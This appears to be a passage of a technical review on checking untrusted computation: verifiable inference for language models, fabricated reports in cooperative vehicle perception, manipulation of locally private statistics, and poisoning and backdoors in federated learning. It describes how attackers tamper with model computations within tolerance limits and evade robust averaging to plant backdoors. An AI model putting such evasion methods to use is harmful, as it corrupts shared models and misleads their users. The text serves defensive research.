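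They then acted as a cheat, making many tiny changes inside the model, each within the limits, to change its answer. This worked in up to 58.6% of attempts against the worst-case limits on BERT-large, an older language model. The square-root limits stopped every attack on BERT-large but allowed up to 2.4% on the newer Qwen3-8B. With the measured limits, none of 1,250 attempts succeeded, and none of 1,000 honest runs caused a dispute. A better attack might still succeed more often.

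When the theoretical limits can't settle a dispute, a small committee reruns the operation and votes, using the measured limits. TAO therefore relies on most of the committee being honest, while Verde needs only one honest provider. If 30% of the available computers are dishonest and five are chosen at random, most of the five will be dishonest 16% of the time, but all five will be dishonest only 0.24% of the time.

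In normal use, TAO adds only 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B. But somebody has to rerun the model to notice a false answer, which takes about as much computing power as the original run. A challenger receives a reward only for finding a cheat. If cheating is rare, checking is unprofitable, so people may stop doing it, which makes cheating attractive again. A client could avoid this by paying someone to check a fixed share of the answers.

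### Fortytwo: choosing the best answer

The providers in Verde and TAO all run the same model, but *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) lets each computer run any model. Every computer answers the question and then compares pairs of answers from the others, writing a short explanation for each choice. The system turns these comparisons into a ranking with a formula like the one used for sports teams, in which an answer of quality 3 beats an answer of quality 1 with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Computers that have judged well in the past have more influence.

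On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this method chose the right answer 85.90% of the time, compared with 68.69% for a simple majority vote among the same models. A right answer given by only a minority of the models can win if the others rate its reasoning as better.

Fortytwo therefore helps a customer who wants a good answer and doesn't mind where it comes from. It doesn't show that a particular model ran, so Prime Intellect couldn't use it to check whether a contributor had used INTELLECT-2. Its judges can also make the same mistake. Since a computer's reputation depends partly on agreeing with the others, a large dishonest group could raise its members' reputations by voting together.

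### VeriSplit: when the camera needs help

A device with little computing power may itself need a stranger's computer. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *VeriSplit* (2024), a security camera gets help from a games console or a laptop in the same home. The camera becomes the verifier, because the console could return a made-up result to save computation. The camera's manufacturer also may not want another company's console to have access to the pictures or copy the model.

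To hide a picture, the camera adds random numbers to it. Suppose the picture consists of the two numbers (5, 1) and a layer of the model multiplies them by 2 and 3 and adds the products, which should give 13. Beforehand, the camera picks the random numbers (10, 20) and calculates the layer's output for them, which is 80. It then sends (15, 21) to the console, which returns 2 × 15 + 3 × 21 = 93. The camera subtracts 80 and gets 13. The console has done the multiplication for the real picture without having access to it, and the camera did its own multiplication in advance, when speed didn't matter.

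This works only for operations that consist of multiplying and adding, so the camera has to retrieve the results after each layer and do the remaining steps itself. Hiding the model requires at least two helpers that don't share what they receive. The masks also hide the picture less completely with ordinary floating-point numbers than with exact arithmetic.

To guard against false results, the helper commits to its intermediate values with a Merkle tree. The camera later recalculates some of these values when it has time, so checking doesn't delay the result. VeriSplit cut inference time by 28–83% compared with running the model on the camera, depending on the protections used. But the camera may already have acted on a false result by the time it finds the error. This is acceptable for an hourly lorry count but dangerous for a face-recognition lock.

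VeriSplit protects the camera from its helpers but not from its owner, so it wouldn't reassure the city.

### How large a deposit must be

Checking a random part of the work, as Prime Intellect did, takes little compute and is very effective against a provider who cheats often. If a client checks 5% of jobs and each check is reliable, a provider who returns 100 false results escapes detection with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, but one who returns a single false result escapes 95% of the time.

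A deposit can make even a single false result unprofitable. Suppose the client checks 5% of jobs, and a provider who cheats on one job gains an amount g if it isn't checked but loses the deposit D if it is. On average he gains 0.95g and loses 0.05D, so cheating loses money if D is more than 19g. If cheating saves $1 of computing time, the deposit must exceed $19. If the client checks only 1% of jobs, it must exceed $99.

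The same formula gives a larger deposit if the check can miss a false result. If the client checks 5% of jobs and the check misses half of the false results it examines, the client catches only 2.5% of all false results, and the deposit has to be more than 39 times the gain.

A provider can also submit many false results before the first check is complete. If he submits 100, he almost certainly loses his deposit but keeps the gain from about 95 of them, so with a single deposit of 19g he comes out about 76g ahead. To prevent this, the client needs either a deposit for every unchecked job or a rule that one false result cancels payment for the whole group. Prime Intellect's rejection of entire files works like the second remedy.

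Large deposits make false alarms more serious. Suppose an honest provider does 10,000 jobs a day, the client checks 500 of them, and the check wrongly fails one honest result in 1,000. The provider has a 39% chance of losing a deposit on any day. Before taking a deposit, the client should repeat the check more carefully, for example by finding the disputed operation, as Verde does.

A deposit also deters only people who cheat for a gain the client can estimate. The calculation works for a contributor who cheats to save a dollar of computing time, but someone who wants to plant a flaw in INTELLECT-2 may not care about losing $19. For the haulage firm, a single false count in the week of the decision could be worth $30,000, so the deposit would have to exceed $570,000, and nobody hosting a camera in their window would pay that much.

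A client can also spot-check the computation within a single job. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to every intermediate value. The client then picks one number in the output, checks that it follows from the numbers in the layer before, picks one of those at random, and continues back to the input. Checking random places didn't work well, because the differences between two models tend to appear only in the late layers, which a path from the output always includes.

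This method takes the provider milliseconds, whereas a zero-knowledge proof takes minutes, and it caught every substitution of a very different model in tests by Anchuri and colleagues. It protects much less well against someone who changes only a few values, since a random path may miss them. It also reveals some of the model's weights and internal values. They therefore recommend it for customers who send many requests and can impose penalties.

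These costs come on top of renting the computers. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, complain that work on decentralised AI has mostly shown that large models can be trained this way, without rigorously comparing the cost with that of centralised services. If Verde's providers use 3.2 times as much GPU time, for example, the client saves money only if they charge less than a third of the usual hourly price.

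### When two providers are the same person

Verde's guarantee requires at least one honest provider, but a client can't easily tell whether two providers are independent. Someone who registers twice and receives both copies of a job can return the same false answer from both accounts.

Choosing providers at random helps as long as false accounts are rare. If a cheater controls 10% of the accounts, he gets both copies of a job only 1% of the time. But accounts are easy to create. If there are 1,000 honest providers and he registers 1,000 false accounts, he gets both copies 25% of the time. If the client uses five providers instead of two, the cheater gets all five copies about 3% of the time.

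A deposit for each account makes this more expensive. At $19 each, 1,000 accounts would tie up $19,000, but the cheat gets the money back if nobody catches him. Fortytwo requires new computers to pass tests in their declared subjects, so each account takes some computing time to create. That should discourage people from creating thousands of accounts on a laptop, but it might not stop someone with one powerful machine, who could take the tests for a hundred accounts in turn.

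Separate people can also collude. The client can make this harder by not telling providers who else has the job. It should also ask each provider for a commitment to its answer before revealing anyone else's, so that a provider can't copy an answer instead of doing the work.

Even providers who have never communicated may not be independent. Arun and colleagues warn that such providers may rent machines in the same data centre and suffer the same fault. They may also use the same faulty software and so return identical wrong answers, in which case no dispute will reach the referee. A client can reduce this risk by choosing providers with different data centres and different suppliers, but it would have to verify those details as well.

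## Cars that share what they detect: checking reports against each other

Unlike Prime Intellect, the city doesn't have the input, so it can't recompute the lorry camera's count. But a second camera on the same street would film the same lorries, and the city could compare the two counts. This would test whether the counts match the actual traffic on the street, which a proof of inference cannot do.

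Researchers have studied such comparisons closely for cars that send each other what they detect. They call this cooperative, collaborative or collective perception.

### Seeing past a parked van

Suppose a parked van hides an oncoming motorcycle from a car about to turn left. A car across the junction can see the motorcycle and send its position by radio. Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, measured the benefit at a roundabout, using a test set-up that combined a simulator with a real vehicle. Sharing data increased the visible area by 260%. With six connected vehicles, the proportion of occupied space they detected rose from 82% to 94%.

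Cars can share data at three stages of processing. In early fusion they send raw measurements, usually from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In intermediate fusion they send features, the numbers a neural network computes partway through its analysis. In late fusion each car finishes the analysis and sends a list of detected objects with their positions. Raw measurements keep the most detail but need the most bandwidth, and most research uses features as a compromise.

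Each car signs its messages with a certified key, so someone without a key can't pose as a car. But someone who controls a registered car can change the data before the car signs it. The message then has a valid signature even if it reports a lorry that doesn't exist or leaves out a real cyclist.

### What one false report can do

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) carried out the first broad study of this threat in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, presented at USENIX Security 2024. They assume that the attacker controls the hardware and software of at least one participating car, that some other cars are honest, and that nobody can break the encryption between them. The attacker wants another car to detect an object that isn't there, which can make it brake hard, or to miss a real one, which can cause a collision.

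In simulation, false data invented or hid an object in at least 86% of attempts when cars shared raw measurements or features. When they shared lists of objects, inventing an object worked 98.7% of the time, but hiding one worked only 0.3% of the time. A system that accepts every object on any list will accept an invented one, and leaving a real object off one list doesn't remove it from the others.

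### Comparing maps of free and occupied road

Zhang and colleagues' defence, called CAD, has the cars exchange simple maps alongside their usual data:

1. Each car removes the ground from its LiDAR measurements and groups the remaining points into objects.
2. It divides the road into three kinds of area. An area with an object is occupied, and the ground between the sensor and the nearest object in each direction is free. Anything behind an object or more than about 50 metres away is unknown.
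3. It sends this map, about 10 kilobytes, with the motion of each object.
4. The receiving car moves the objects on every map to where they should be at the time of its own latest measurement.
5. It looks for places that one map marks as free and another as occupied. It then merges the maps and drops the disputed places, except where its own map covers them.
6. It compares the merged map with the objects it has detected from everyone's shared data. A detected object on free ground may be an invention. If there is no detected object in an occupied area, someone may have hidden one.

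The "unknown" label prevents many false accusations, because a car's map doesn't conflict with other maps about places the car can't see. The fourth step matters because a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so two untampered maps can show it in different places. In a test with delayed measurements, CAD found about 60% of invented objects with this correction and 35% without it.

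An attacker can get past the fifth step by sending an honest map with false features. The sixth step still works, because a false object affects the receiving car only if it appears among that car's detections, where it conflicts with the honest maps.

The whole check took 92 milliseconds on a computer in a car, just under the tenth of a second between LiDAR measurements.

### Tests in simulation and at Mcity

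For the simulated tests, Zhang and colleagues prepared 300 scenarios with an invented object and 300 with a hidden one. Each scenario had three to five connected cars, including one attacker and one victim, and the invented or hidden object was within 30 metres of the victim.

According to the paper's summary, CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The detailed results are somewhat weaker, with detection between 81% and 84% for each type of attack and false-alarm rates from 2.0% to 5.6%. Smaller objects were harder to judge, and the false-alarm rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for vehicles.

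They also drove three cars with LiDAR around Mcity, a mock town for vehicle tests at the University of Michigan, and recorded eight dangerous situations. They added false data to the recordings and ran Baidu's Apollo driving software on them. In one situation, the victim car was turning right on a green light and Apollo stopped for a car that didn't exist. In another, the victim was pulling out of a parking space while false data hid a car coming from behind, and Apollo reported a collision.

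CAD exposed both. In the first case, a third car had a clear view of the empty road where the victim had detected a car. In the second, the victim's own LiDAR had measured the approaching car, and the warning came 2.1 seconds before the possible collision. The warnings in the other recordings came at least 1.5 seconds ahead, which is enough time for software to brake, but a human driver would have to react quickly.

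### If one car in a thousand lies

A false-alarm rate of 3% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many cars send false data. Suppose 100,000 cars each send one report, one car in a thousand lies, and the summary's rates apply to each report:

| | Reports | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False | 100 | About 92 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 2,997 |

About 97% of the alarms would concern honest cars. Catching every dishonest car would hardly change this share, because the honest cars would still set off 2,997 alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

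The real proportion could be higher or lower, because Zhang and colleagues calculated their rates over whole LiDAR images rather than per car, and included ordinary detection errors. More than 80% of the false alarms were for places over 60 metres from any honest car, and a car could ignore most of those for the moment. If ignoring them removed 80% of the false alarms in the example, about 87% of the remaining alarms would still be false.

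These numbers matter a great deal if an alarm makes a car brake on a motorway or leads someone to revoke the sender's certificate, but less if it only makes the car treat one patch of road with caution.

Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but by less than if errors in successive images were independent, because a car with a poor view of a junction still has a poor view a tenth of a second later. With independent errors, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000, while the check would still catch 77% of liars three times running. Only about 3% of the alarms would then be false.

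Reports from honest cars can also disagree for several reasons. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026), a review, lists errors in the cars' own positions, differences in timing, and different sensors or detection software.

### Smaller lies and poorer views

In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) retested CAD on the same simulated scenarios and broadly confirmed the original results for ordinary attacks. Three other defences, which don't exchange maps, stopped only 12–21% of the same attacks. But CAD did much worse when the invented objects were in places that the honest cars saw poorly.

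A false report can also be much less obvious than an invented car. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied false data that slightly shift a real car's apparent position, so that the car seems to drift into the next lane. The false position still mostly overlaps the true one, so it barely conflicts with the maps. In simulated driving, such data made a car brake for no reason in 9 of 12 runs.

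Zhang, Zhang and Mao also built a defence called PoseGuard. It picks out the objects that could affect the car's own route and, for each one, compares only the data that each car has sent about it. The altered data make up less than 0.3% of what a car shares, so they have little effect on a comparison of everything at once.

| False data | Test | Caught by CAD | Caught by PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
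| Invented object | Simulation | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Hidden object | Simulation | 90.1% | Not tested |
| Invented object where honest cars see poorly | Simulation | 32.0% | Not tested |
| Slightly moved object | Simulation | 5–13% | 58–84% |
| Slightly moved object | Recordings from real roads | About 6% | 49–53% |

The first three rows come from Tao and colleagues. In the last two rows, both defences had a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would produce even more false alarms than in the example above. The weaker results on real roads suggest that simulations overstate how well these defences work. Zhang, Zhang and Mao say that PoseGuard is not a guaranteed solution. They tested academic software, so carmakers' own systems may do better or worse.

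### One lie among many true reports

A car can also build up a good reputation and then use it to pass off false reports. Suppose it reports 19 objects correctly and hides the twentieth for 30 images in a row. It has been wrong about the hidden object every time, but right 570 times out of 600 overall, or 95% of the time, which may be better than an honest car with a dirty sensor.

SABER, the system presented by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, keeps a separate trust score for each suspicious object, and a car's overall trust can't exceed its lowest score. To avoid punishing honest mistakes, SABER also keeps a running total that rises with each contradiction and falls with each agreement, and it starts a separate score only when this total passes a limit. This helps distinguish honest errors from attacks because most honest errors in the simulations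 were brief and concerned objects more than 50 metres away. To be useful to an attacker, a false report has to persist and concern something close.

SABER detected invented objects at a rate up to 67 percentage points higher than LUCIA, an earlier defence, with fewer false alarms. But it assumes a single attacker, and it doesn't cover a car that hides an object by saying it couldn't see that part of the road. As with a missing lorry count, it is hard to prove that the omission is dishonest.

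The problem is harder when there are several attackers. According to *CP-uniGuard* (2025), the earlier defence ROBOSAC requires advance knowledge of how likely cars are to be malicious, which is usually unavailable. *GLST* (2026) combines three comparisons between a car's own data and its neighbours' data, and reports much better protection against attackers who coordinate.

In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) don't trust even the receiving car's own sensors, because someone could shine false laser pulses at them. They use the previous image as the reference instead. If two successive images each contain ten objects and nine match, the similarity is 9/(10 + 10 − 9), or 0.82. Unattacked images scored about 0.8 on average, and attacked ones rarely scored more than 0.3.

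To find cars that send false data, Yu and colleagues randomly split the cars into two groups for each image and check each group's combined result. If k cars send false data, each group has about a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of containing none of them. So if a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two such cars, and they are likely to be the ones that are almost never in a group that passes. This restored detection precision to 79–87% of its level before the attack. But the method assumes that the first image is correct, so an attacker who is already sending false data when the comparison begins could make the false scene the reference.

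### When another observer helps

Cross-checking works best when several observers have a clear view of the same place and physical rules limit what a false report can plausibly claim. Antonopoulos and colleagues list several such rules. A car shouldn't report an object that its sensors could not detect from its claimed position. If it claims to be in another car's view, that car should detect it there. The evidence against a report is stronger when it contradicts several cars than when it contradicts one.

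That last rule fails if one person controls the several cars. Suppose each car is right about a patch of road 90% of the time, and the patch is equally likely to be occupied or free before any car reports. In the formula that Antonopoulos and colleagues use, each report of "occupied" multiplies the odds that the patch is occupied by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each report of "free" divides them by 9. Two reports of "occupied" and one of "free" give odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability that the patch is occupied. The formula assumes that the cars' errors are independent. If an attacker makes two cars report an object on an empty patch, and the only honest car correctly reports "free", the formula still gives 90%.

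CAD limits the damage by never letting other cars overrule the receiving car's own map. Using that map alone, CAD detected 70–78% of invented objects, and adding the other cars' maps raised this to 80–85%. The city has no equivalent of the receiving car's map unless it installs its own camera.

Cross-checking can't help when only one car sees a place. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) points out that another car is useful because it reports what the receiver can't see, which is also the part the receiver can't check. In the turning example, the van blocks the receiver's view, so the receiver needs the report from the car across the junction but can't check it. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, honest maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim. But there were three to five connected cars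 nearby, and on a quiet road at night there may be only two.

Finally, even honest observers can all be deceived. If someone puts a dummy car on the road, every LiDAR will measure it and every map will correctly mark the place as occupied.

### A second counter on the lorry street

Suppose the city asks a second household, 200 metres down the same street, to put up a counter. If there is no junction or depot between the two cameras, every lorry that passes one should pass the other. Holding a screen in front of the first lens is no longer enough, because the second camera still films the real street.

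Honest counts will differ a little. If 40 lorries pass in an hour and each camera independently misses 10% of them, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so a gap of more than 8 would be rare. An owner who hid four lorries an hour would usually go unnoticed in any single hour. After ten hours he would have hidden 40, but the standard deviation of the total difference would be only about 8.5. The city should therefore compare daily or weekly totals as well as hourly ones.

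A constant difference doesn't average out this way. A tree in front of one camera might make it miss more lorries than the other every day. The city should first have someone count by hand for a few hours and adjust for such differences.

Comparing the times when lorries pass is a stronger check than comparing hourly totals. A lorry at 30 km/h takes 24 seconds to cover the 200 metres between the cameras. If both cameras recorded passing times, an invented lorry at the first window would need a matching record at the second about 24 seconds earlier or later, depending on its direction. With 20 lorries an hour in each direction and a tolerance of five seconds either way, an invented time would have a match by chance only about 6% of the time. The cameras would have to send a list of times instead of one hourly number, but they still wouldn't need to send pictures or number plates.

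If the counts disagree, the city knows that at least one is wrong but not which. Unlike Verde's referee, the city can't rerun the disputed step, because the lorries have gone. It can add a third counter or send someone to count the next day, although a cheat who notices the visitor may report accurately until the visitor leaves.

An alarm is also stronger evidence of cheating here than it is among cars. If one owner in ten on disputed streets cheats, instead of one in a thousand, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make only 23% of the alarms false. Honest households would still be accused often enough that a visit is a better first response than a penalty.

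Which household provides the second count matters more than which camera it uses. Two neighbours who both want the street closed may each exaggerate, and their counts could agree even if they never discussed it. It would be better to pair a resident who wants the closure with someone who opposes it, perhaps the haulage firm. If their counts match, the city has good reason to believe them, because neither would willingly support the other's lie.

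Opponents' cameras can produce matching counts that are wrong or misleading. If both run the same model and it counts some vans as lorries, both counts will be too high. If a resident's friend drives a lorry up and down the street forty times, both cameras will correctly record forty passes and their times.

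## SLAPP: statistics and training updates from devices that may lie

A second camera helps the city only if the city can compare the two reports. Some organisations collect data from thousands of devices, need only a total or an average, and arrange not to learn what any single device measured. This protects the devices' owners, but it makes a false report much harder to recognise.

SLAPP, a design from 2025, has small devices prove that they honestly computed the statistics and training updates they report. Other systems tolerate some false reports but limit how much each report can change the result.

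### Randomised response

Suppose an electricity company is considering a cheaper midday tariff and wants to know how many of 10,000 homes use a lot of power at noon. Each home's smart meter can answer yes or no, but a "yes" suggests that somebody is at home, which people may not want to tell the company.

With local differential privacy, each meter adds random noise to its answer before sending it. In the simplest method, randomised response, the meter sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 1, the meter sends the true answer 73.1% of the time, so a home that uses a lot of power is 2.72 times as likely to send a "yes" as one that doesn't. Local differential privacy requires this ratio to be at most e^ε for every possible report.

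The company can still estimate how many true answers are yes. If 3,000 homes have a true answer of yes, about 2,193 of them report yes, and so do about 1,883 of the other 7,000, for 40.8% of all reports. The company subtracts the 26.9% that would report yes if every true answer were no, then divides by the difference between 73.1% and 26.9%. The result is 0.139/0.462, or 30%.

### How far 500 liars can move the estimate

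Suppose an owner who wants the tariff alters his meter so that it always reports yes, although the true answer is no. An unaltered meter in his home would have reported yes 26.9% of the time, so he adds 0.731 to the expected number of yeses. When the company divides by 0.462 as usual, its estimate rises by 1.58 homes, or 1.58/n as a share of n homes. In general, the estimated share rises by e^ε/(e^ε − 1) divided by n.

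| ε | Chance that a meter sends the truth | Typical error with 10,000 honest meters | Shift caused by 500 always-yes meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.0 points | 7.9 points |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.0 points | 52.5 points |

At ε = 0.1, 5% of the meters could raise the estimate from 30% to about 83%. If the same 500 owners gave their meters a false answer but let the meters add the noise properly, they would shift the estimate by only 5 points at any ε, so the other 48 points or so come from skipping the noise.

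The company can't pick out the altered meters, because any meter may report yes. If it queried each meter 100 times with fresh noise, it could spot a meter that always reports yes. But about 73 of an honest meter's 100 reports would be true at ε = 1, so the company would also learn that home's true answer, which it had promised not to learn.

A better formula for the estimate wouldn't solve the problem. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that m liars among n devices can cause an error on the order of 1/(ε√n) + m/(εn) in any locally private system where each device reports once without further exchange. The first term comes from the noise that honest devices add for privacy, and the second comes from the liars. The second term is larger when m exceeds √n, which is 100 for 10,000 devices and 1,000 for a million.

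Questions with many possible answers are even more vulnerable. If a phone reports which of d words its owner typed, the possible distortion grows by a further factor of about √d. With 10,000 words and ε = 1, an attacker who controls roughly 1% of the phones can make the statistics useless, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The simplest extension of randomised response to many words allows about √d times more distortion than the best methods.

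Cheu and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing the correct randomisation where manipulation is a concern, for instance by attesting to the devices' software.

### Training updates

In federated learning, devices train a shared model without sending their data to the company. The company sends out the current model. Each device trains it a little on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's weights. The company averages the updates and starts another round.

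Honest updates differ because people's data differ, so an unusual update may come from an honest device in an unusual home. Updates can also reveal something about the data. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of all updates. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that this protects confidentiality but doesn't prevent devices from submitting harmful updates.

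A dishonest device can try to make the shared model less accurate. It can also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger like the symbol that makes an altered detector skip marked lorries.

### Why each run needs the results of earlier ones

*SLAPP*, by Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, explains that ordinary proof of execution, as in VECODI, is not enough for private statistics or federated learning, because a report may depend on data the device stored earlier. An early version appeared in 2024 as *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*.

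A meter that trains a model on five days of hourly readings needs 120 readings from 120 separate runs. Malware could wait until the last reading, replace all 120 with invented ones and then let the approved training function run. The proof would be valid even though the update came from false data.

RAPPOR, a method that Google has deployed, creates a noisy version of each answer once and stores it, so that averaging many reports doesn't reveal the true answer. Each later report adds fresh noise to the stored version. Malware that can edit the stored version can therefore bias every later report.

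The meter has to keep its own data between runs and prove that nobody has changed them, because the company must not see the readings and could use the table of stored noise to undo the noise. If the data were public, the meter could send them to the company after each run and get them back before the next.

### How SLAPP links the runs

Like VECODI, SLAPP relies on TrustZone-M. The function and its data stay in the normal world, while the secure world keeps only a hash of the data. Each run works like this:

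1. The company signs a request that contains the function's name, its settings and a counter that rises with every request.
2. The secure world checks the request, disables interrupts, and hashes the request together with all the program code in the normal world.
3. It starts the function, which first submits its stored data for checking. The secure world hashes the data and compares the result with the hash it kept after the last approved run.
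4. The function does its work, for example by adding a new reading to the data.
5. The function submits the changed data, and the secure world keeps the new hash, but only if the earlier check succeeded.
6. When the function finishes, the secure world signs its output together with the hash from the second step.

Before collecting anything, the company requests a run that empties the stored data. From then on, only approved runs can change the data without detection. If malware edits the 57th reading overnight, the check in the next run fails and the secure world does not sign.

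The company learns that the approved code produced this output, using its settings and data from earlier approved runs. The signature contains neither the data nor their hash, so it reveals nothing about the data beyond what the output reveals. SLAPP doesn't stop malware on the meter from reading the data in the normal world, though the malware can't usefully change them.

SLAPP hashes all the program code in the normal world, so it also covers the shared routines that VECODI's hash leaves out. The company still has to check that the approved function submits its data at the right moments and has no exploitable bugs. It should also check where the function gets its random numbers, because malware that could predict or set them would control the noise.

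Malware can also delete the stored data, after which no run will pass. The company must then decide whether to request a fresh start. If it always does, malware could keep deleting RAPPOR's stored noise until the meter drew noise that suited the attacker. A limit on fresh starts would prevent this but would shut out some honest owners whose meters had lost data through a fault.

### What SLAPP costs

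Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes tested SLAPP on the same type of board as VECODI. They connected the board to an energy meter and had it send noisy readings. Each reading took about 0.68 seconds, from the company's request to its check of the proof. The function that read the meter and added the noise took only 9 milliseconds. Nearly all the remaining time was spent preparing the run, mainly hashing 256 KB of program memory.

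The SLAPP paper reports an overhead of about 1% for these readings, compared with a version that runs the function inside the secure world and also produces a proof. An ordinary meter without proofs would be far faster, but two thirds of a second hardly matters for one reading an hour.

In the second test, the meter trained a small network with eight neurons to forecast electricity use from 120 hourly readings. The whole run took 3.76 seconds, including 3.07 seconds of training. SLAPP needed 17.4 KB of the secure world's flash storage, compared with 71.3 KB for the version that ran everything there. The prototype detected all six simulated attacks, including changes to the stored readings and to the finished model.

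These tests used a secret key shared between the meter and the company. In a simpler test, runs with a shared key took 0.67 seconds. Runs with public-key signatures, which keep the company from forging a meter's proofs, took about one second. Runs with signatures designed to resist quantum computers took about 20 seconds.

### Proving the noise without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a device added its noise correctly, without relying on TrustZone. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026), the device first commits to its answer and some random numbers. The server then sends its own random numbers. The device combines the two sets, computes its noisy report and proves that it followed the rules. Because it committed first, the device can't try different random numbers to get a particular report.

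Average times were below half a second per device, but they combine computation time on a server with estimated network delays. A phone or a meter would probably take longer.

The device can still look at its report and decide not to send it. Suppose the owners of 500 meters whose true answer is no send only the reports that happen to say yes. At ε = 1, about 366 reports go missing, and a company that ignores missing reports estimates 33% instead of the true 30%. At ε = 0.1 it estimates 56%, which is much better than 83% but still badly wrong.

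SLAPP has the same gap, because the signed report passes through the normal world on its way out. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) describes earlier protocols that hide the noisy answer from the respondent, so that he can't quit if he dislikes it. Sun and colleagues cite one such system that needed more than 20 minutes of computation on each side for a single yes-or-no answer.

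They argue that hiding the answer is often unnecessary. For three common methods, they proved that withholding reports causes less error than inventing them, by a factor proportional to √k, where k is the number of possible answers. For k = 4,095, √k is about 64. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so the electricity company would gain less. If a company can't change the devices' software, Sun and colleagues suggest that the server look for suspicious patterns, such as reports that are too similar. This gave errors between those of the other two cases.

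Their proof doesn't show that the owner's original answer was true. He can commit to "yes" whatever his meter measured, whereas SLAPP ties the answer to a reading. But because he can't skip the noise or choose which reports to send, his lie counts as only one home's answer.

### Limiting what a false report can do

A company can also avoid the amplification by having each device add less noise. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes systems in which several servers compute a total together. As long as one server is honest, none of them sees an individual answer.

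A common way to do this is to split each answer into random parts. For example, if every sum keeps only its last two digits, a meter could split the answer 1 into 58 and 43, which add up to 101, and send one part to each server. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and only the two totals are combined. The servers can also detect an invalid answer, such as 1,000 instead of 0 or 1. They can't detect a false 1, but it adds only one home to the total.

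Clipping is a similar limit for training updates. It shrinks any update above a set size. Suppose 19 honest devices want to raise a weight by 0.1 and a dishonest one sends 10. The plain average is 0.595. If the company clips every value at 0.2, the average is 0.105. The median, the middle value, is 0.1.

With secure aggregation, the server can't see the updates to clip them, so each device has to prove that its hidden update is within the limit. *RoFL* (2021) does this with range proofs, which took the server 19 to 20 seconds per device to check and combine when an update had 262,000 numbers. For 100 devices, that is more than half an hour per round if the server handles them one after another. *Armadillo* (2025) also combines secure aggregation with proofs of an update's size. It builds on an efficient proof that accepts everything below a lower limit and rejects everything above a higher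 one. That proof gives no guarantee between the two limits, so *Armadillo* can't rely on it alone.

Even an exact range proof shows only that an update is small, not that the device trained on real data or trained at all.

### Where robust averaging still fails

Robust averaging goes further than clipping by comparing the updates and reducing the influence of unusual ones. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such defences against an attacker who knows the defence and sees all the honest updates before sending his own. The attacker tried to plant a backdoor in an image classifier trained by 20 devices.

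| Defence | Dishonest devices needed, out of 20 | Backdoor worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 90% of attempts |
| Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours | 1 | 97% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 99.8% |
| FLAME, which filters, clips and adds noise | 2 | 56% |
| Multi-Metrics, which combines three measures of distance | 4 | 99% |

An attacker can get around clipping by scaling every harmful update to the maximum permitted size. He can get around Krum by blending his update with the average honest one until Krum selects it. He can shift the median only slightly in each weight, but a network has so many weights that the small shifts add up. *BackFed* (2025), a collection of standard tests, likewise found that medians and trimmed averages, which drop the extreme values, can't effectively stop attackers who take part in many rounds.

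Few real attackers can see every honest update, but the attack in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) needs much less information. Twenty percent of the devices carry the same malware but never communicate with each other. Each one measures how much the shared model changes from round to round, uses this to estimate how much honest updates differ, and shifts its own update in a harmful direction by a similar amount.

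In a test on handwritten digits, this cut accuracy by 12 percentage points when the server used the median, and by about 80 when it used FLAME or SignGuard, another filter. A company with some test data would notice such a drop and could refuse to use the model. It would be much less likely to notice a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor still performs well on ordinary pictures.

FLTrust held up best overall, losing 7 points in the same test. It compares the updates with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset. Fenaux and colleagues' defence also needs trusted data. It filters the updates, then retrains the model on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the total. Three versions of it withstood every attack they tried. Mouri and colleagues object that keeping clients' data on the server goes against the purpose of federated learning. The objection is weaker if volunteers supply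 the data or the company collects its own, but then someone has to make sure the data are genuine and representative.

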